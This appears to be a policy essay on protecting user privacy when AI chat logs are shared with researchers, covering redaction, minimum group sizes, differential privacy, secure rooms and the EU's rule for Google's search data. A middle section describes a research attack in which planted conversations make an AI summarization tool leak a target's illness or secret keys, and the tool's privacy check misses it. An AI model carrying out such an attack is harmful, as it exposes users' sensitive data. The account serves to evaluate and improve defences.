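The simplest protection is to delete names, phone numbers, addresses and other direct identifiers. Software can do this cheaply for millions of conversations while keeping most of the text intact. But the remaining details are often enough to identify someone, as they were in Li's six interviews.

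AI models are also unreliable at deciding what to leave out. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Anthropic Insights, the tool behind Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, and gave it 100 invented medical chats. The tool first tells a model to summarize each chat and leave out personally identifiable information. When Claude Haiku 3 wrote the summaries, 53% still contained the person's gender, 49% the illness, 27% a symptom and 22% the age.

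This may not count as a failure, because the instruction's examples of identifying information include names, locations and phone numbers, but not age or illness. Annamalai and colleagues argue, however, that Anthropic's original paper on the tool promised broader protection.

A stricter instruction would make the data less useful, because studies often need the same details that identify people. Researchers can't study the quality of medical advice if they don't know what was wrong with the patient, and an interview about a research project is of little use if the project is left out.

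### Minimum group sizes

A company can also publish only descriptions of groups and withhold any group below a minimum size. This protects people because a description that fits hundreds of users reveals little about any one of them. The main drawback is that it hides rare events, which are often what safety researchers most want to find.

If the minimum is *k* conversations and the sample contains *n*, the rarest pattern that researchers can expect to see has a rate of *k*/*n*. With a hypothetical minimum of 50 and a sample of 250,000, the size that each outside team had in Anthropic's pilot, that rate is 1 in 5,000.

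| How often the pattern occurs | Expected number in a sample of 250,000 | Sample needed to expect 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 12.5 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.25 | 50 million |

The limit is approximate because counts vary by chance. A pattern with a true rate of exactly 1 in 5,000 would reach 50 conversations only about half the time. A pattern would need a true rate of about 1 in 4,000 to have a 95% chance of reaching 50.

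An event that is rare in a sample may still happen often. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, something that happens in 1 in 100,000 of them happens 1,000 times a day. It would appear only two or three times in the sample, so the minimum would remove it. If the company raised the minimum to 500, researchers could not see anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 500 conversations.

The same rule would have made the outage archives much less useful. In Dunn and colleagues' data, 80% of interruptions affected no more than ten customers, so a minimum of 50 customers would delete more than 80% of the records. SAIFI and SAIDI would change much less, but researchers could no longer tell whether one street kept losing power. Massachusetts can publish the town and street of every sustained interruption because these records reveal so little about anyone.

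A larger sample would bring some rare events back. It would take less computing to have an automatic detector look for one kind of harm in, say, 50 million conversations, and then group only the ones it flags. If the harm occurred in 1 in 100,000 conversations, there would be 500 real cases, enough for several groups of 50. But if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations, it would add about 50,000 false alarms, and the real cases would be about 1% of what the researchers received.

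Minimum group sizes don't always protect people either. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, anyone can work out that it is one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful unless it also reveals something about an identifiable person.

A description can expose everyone in a group, for example by revealing something sensitive about the members of one recognizable religious congregation. The right minimum group size therefore depends on the subject. Anthropic points out that narrowing a group to 20 real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they asked for advice on ending a relationship.

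### The dispute over Anthropic Insights

Anthropic Insights combines the removal of personal details with a minimum group size and a staff review. Specialists disagree about how well this works.

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave them to privacy testers at Imperial College London, along with a document describing the risks the tool should guard against. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 worth of Claude use, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

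This is good evidence that someone who only reads the published results would find it hard to identify a user. But the testers received results that Anthropic had already produced, so the test could not show what happens when an attacker influences the data beforehand.

Annamalai and colleagues studied that situation. Their attacker plants conversations that make the tool reveal a particular person's illness. They tested this on their own copy of the tool, not on Anthropic's system, and they made several assumptions:

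- The attacker can get conversations into the data that the tool analyzes.
- The attacker knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible illnesses.
- The attacker knows which AI models the tool uses and has some idea of the minimum group size.
- The target's conversation is in the sample, and the attacker can read the published descriptions.

The targets were invented patients, and the team mixed their chats with real conversations from WildChat. The attacker could decline to guess when the published descriptions did not reveal an illness.

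| Models running the copy | Other conversations in the sample | Symptoms the attacker knew | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

The 65% in Annamalai and colleagues' summary comes from a copy of the tool that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Anthropic wrote the tool's instructions for Claude, so the rows for Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more relevant, although those are also older models.

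In every Claude test in the table, the attacker was right whenever it named an illness. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right more often, 22% of the time compared with 17%, but there was no way to tell which of its guesses were right. For the people affected, having their illness reliably inferred is a much more serious loss of privacy than a lucky guess.

The attack also worked outside medical chats. The team invented 100 coding requests that each contained a secret key for an online service, and the attacker recovered 56 of the keys from the Claude copy. When the team ran the tool's automatic privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had recovered an illness, the check flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible privacy score.

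#### Is the attack practical?

In its document on privacy risks, Anthropic called attacks using planted conversations "extremely difficult in practice". It announces the dates of a sample only after the study, so attackers wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. A random sample from so much traffic would include few of their conversations, and the results would still have to pass automatic and human review. Anthropic concluded that such an attack was possible but would take far more effort than the reward justified.

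The numbers partly support this. The attack's success rate fell quickly as the sample grew, and Anthropic's samples are more than twice as large as the largest in the test. The target's conversation would also have to be in the sample. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the chance of that would be 1 in 400. With a 2% success rate, the attacker's overall chance of learning a particular person's illness would be about 1 in 20,000.

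Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because outside researchers now help design the studies. A dishonest researcher, or someone they know, could know the question in advance and might be able to guess the dates. METR's sample, for example, covered the weeks before and after a model release. Anthropic considered both a malicious researcher and a stranger who plants conversations, but separately, and its main argument against the stranger is much weaker against someone who knows the study. Annamalai and colleagues also note that an attacker might need to insert millions of conversations, and they cite Anthropic's report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate at that scale.

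Kairouz, one of the three, works at Google, which competes with Anthropic and has built a rival privacy tool. The paper is nevertheless open about its assumptions. The team told Anthropic about the attack before publication. Anthropic questioned the attack's feasibility but acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring improvements, such as better filtering of sensitive details.

In *Research highlight*, Desfontaines, a privacy engineer, thinks companies too easily convince themselves that informal protections work, and he wants them to explain why they don't use methods with a mathematical guarantee. But he adds that Anthropic may not need such a method in practice, partly because it samples its data and was not sharing the results publicly. The second reason no longer applies, since Anthropic has published the results of its pilot.

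On this evidence, the privacy risk to any one Claude user is small, but Anthropic has not shown that its tool can protect users from a determined insider. Anthropic could test this by adding invented patients to a test sample and letting the Imperial team plant conversations before the tool runs.

### Differential privacy

The mathematical guarantee Desfontaines has in mind is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one record from a published result, no matter what else they know. The usual method is to add a controlled amount of random noise.

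Suppose that *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that are the same except for one record, and *M* is the process that produces the result. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

This means adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side.

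Suppose a company counts the conversations in a sample that mention a rare illness. The count is 3 if Maria's conversation is among them and 2 if it isn't. An outsider who already knows about the other two would learn from the exact count whether Maria's conversation mentions the illness. The company therefore adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 1, it might publish 3.4. That result is 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 3 as if it is 2, so an outsider who was 50% sure that Maria has the illness would now be 73% sure.

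| ε | Largest change in the odds (*e*^ε) | Most certain an outsider can become, starting from 50% | Average error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1 |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 0.2 |
| 25 | 72 billion times | Practically 100% | 0.04 |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. With ε = 25, however, the formula promises almost nothing.

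Each answer reveals a little more, so asking more questions requires more noise in each answer to keep the same total privacy protection. In the simplest method of accounting, the ε values add up, so a study with 100 questions and a total ε of 1 can use only 0.01 for each. The average error in each count then rises from 1 to 100. That barely changes the count for a subject that comes up in 25,000 conversations, but it hides a subject that comes up in 50, so differential privacy also makes rare harms hard to detect.

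If the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, it is also weaker for people with many conversations. For someone with 20 in the sample, the ε that applies to all of them together is 20 times as high.

#### Applying it to chats

Written summaries are harder to protect than counts because you can't simply add random noise to a sentence as you can to a number. Google's URANIA groups and describes conversations much as Anthropic's tool does, but with differential privacy. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version set up to be vulnerable.

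With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the illnesses the attacker named were right, depending on which AI models ran the system, compared with 100% on the researchers' copy of Anthropic's tool. URANIA's random noise sometimes made it mention an illness that nobody in the group had, so the attacker could no longer be certain. With ε = 50, between 58% and 100% of the illnesses named were right.

The noise therefore helped even where the formal guarantee was almost worthless. But URANIA's own developers found that its summaries covered fewer topics and were worse in other ways, even with weak privacy settings. A false illness in a description also misleads an honest researcher as much as an attacker.

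A company could instead release synthetic data, meaning invented records with roughly the same statistical patterns as the real ones. *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) cites an earlier study of school data that did this with differential privacy. Only 36% of researchers' analyses of the synthetic data gave the same result on the real data. School datasets are often small, which makes the problem worse, so synthetic data might work better for a large set of chats.

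### Secure rooms

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, EU regulators can already require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data can't leave. This may be a physical room or a computer system that researchers use remotely, and staff usually check the results before releasing them.

Secure rooms are the best of these options for studying rare harms. A researcher in a secure room could read the two or three dangerous conversations that a minimum group size would remove from a sample, and see what went wrong.

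The main drawback is delay. Ito and colleagues cite waits of 8 to 15 months at three providers of UK health data. For a study across several European countries, researchers could expect to wait about six months for approval and another six for the data. They usually have to submit an analysis plan before seeing the data, which is difficult if they don't know what the records contain.

The arrangement also relies on trusting the researchers. Software can stop a researcher from copying a conversation but not from remembering it, and a researcher might recognize an acquaintance. Users may object to a stranger reading their chats even if nothing leaks. Outage records hardly raise this problem, because reading them doesn't intrude on anyone.

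Ito and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers explore synthetic data first and then send their code to the organization that holds the real data. Staff run it, check the output and return the results. In a five-week trial, four graduate students made 38 such requests. Staff rejected four, and the students withdrew eight. The students didn't think findings from the synthetic data alone were good enough to publish.

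Synthetic chats might suit AI companies. In Anthropic's pilot, synthetic chats modeled on Claude's own traffic could have revealed some of the problems that the tests on WildChat missed, if they had been realistic enough.

### How the EU set the rule for Google's search data

In most of these cases, the company that holds the data decides how to protect it. It may judge poorly or use privacy as an excuse to withhold data it doesn't want to share. The European Union faced this problem with Google's search records and wrote the rule for protecting them itself.

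The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines. Google began offering a dataset in 2024. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the dataset included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The European Commission found that Google's approach removed 90% to 100% of unique searches, and that rivals showed no meaningful interest in the remaining data.

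This is the same conflict as with rare harms in chat logs. Rivals need the unusual searches because they can answer common questions without Google's help. PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* reports that about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new.

In July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to use a different method:

1. Remove usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could connect one person's searches. Google may keep up to three searches together when they are clearly attempts at the same question.
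2. Delete any search containing a name, address or other word that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year.
3. Delete the longest 5% of searches in each language.
4. Replace the user's location with a large region, and check that at least 1,000 users share the same region, language and type of device. If they don't, use the country instead, and delete the search if the group is still too small.

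Google applied its minimum to the number of people who had typed the whole search. The biggest change is that the Commission instead counts how many people used each word and how many share the same background details. A search that only one person has made can therefore remain in the data if all its words are common. This keeps many of the searches that rivals need, but Wolters Kluwer notes that a unique combination of ordinary words may still be revealing.

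Contracts are supposed to cover the remaining risk. Rivals must keep the data in a separate computing environment, may not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone, and must delete it after 13 months. Independent auditors check the rivals before they receive any data and at least once a year afterward.

Desfontaines helped the Commission design the method. He explains that it doesn't offer a formal guarantee like differential privacy because the noise required would have made the data largely useless for improving a search engine. The method also protects only the person who searches. If Alice looks up Bob, the method hides Alice but may leave Bob's name in the record if enough people have searched for it.

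#### Google's objections

Google opposed the plan. The Commission's April draft required groups of only 50 users, and Google said its team had taken less than two hours to identify people in data processed that way. According to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, Pujol of Brave, which has a competing search engine, also thought the draft did not protect users.

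Desfontaines objects that Google ignored the contracts, used more resources than a rival realistically would, and mostly didn't check whether its identifications were correct. The Commission paid him for his work, and he has also worked on anonymization at Google, so he is not neutral. He admits that some of Google's findings were serious enough to require changes. The final order raised the minimum from 50 to 1,000, used much larger regions and removed sponsored results.

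Google had a commercial reason to exaggerate the risk, but its test still improved the rule. The process worked partly because the Commission had its own experts who could test the company's claims.

Google appealed the order to the EU's General Court in late September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026) quotes Google's complaint that the order would expose private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Google also asked the court to suspend the order, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. The court does not appear to have ruled, and Google is due to start sharing the data in January 2027.

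#### Would the same rule work for conversations?

An AI regulator could use the Commission's process to set a minimum group size for AI data, instead of leaving each company to choose its own. The Commission published a draft rule, let the company criticize it, and strengthened it in response. It will review the rule every two years and can reopen it sooner if someone finds a new way to identify people.

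The rule would not work for conversations, because they are too long. Its length limit for English is between 50 and 75 characters, which is shorter than many single messages to a chatbot. Even without the length limit, deleting every conversation that contains a rare word would remove most of them. Suppose each word has a 0.5% chance of being rare, independently of the others. A five-word search then has a 97.5% chance of containing no rare words, but a 1,000-word conversation has only a 0.7% chance.

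If the company deleted only the rare words, the remaining text might still describe one person's illness, job and family in common words. A regulator that wanted researchers to study the full text would therefore probably have to require them to read it in a secure room, and set minimum group sizes for the statistics that anyone can download.
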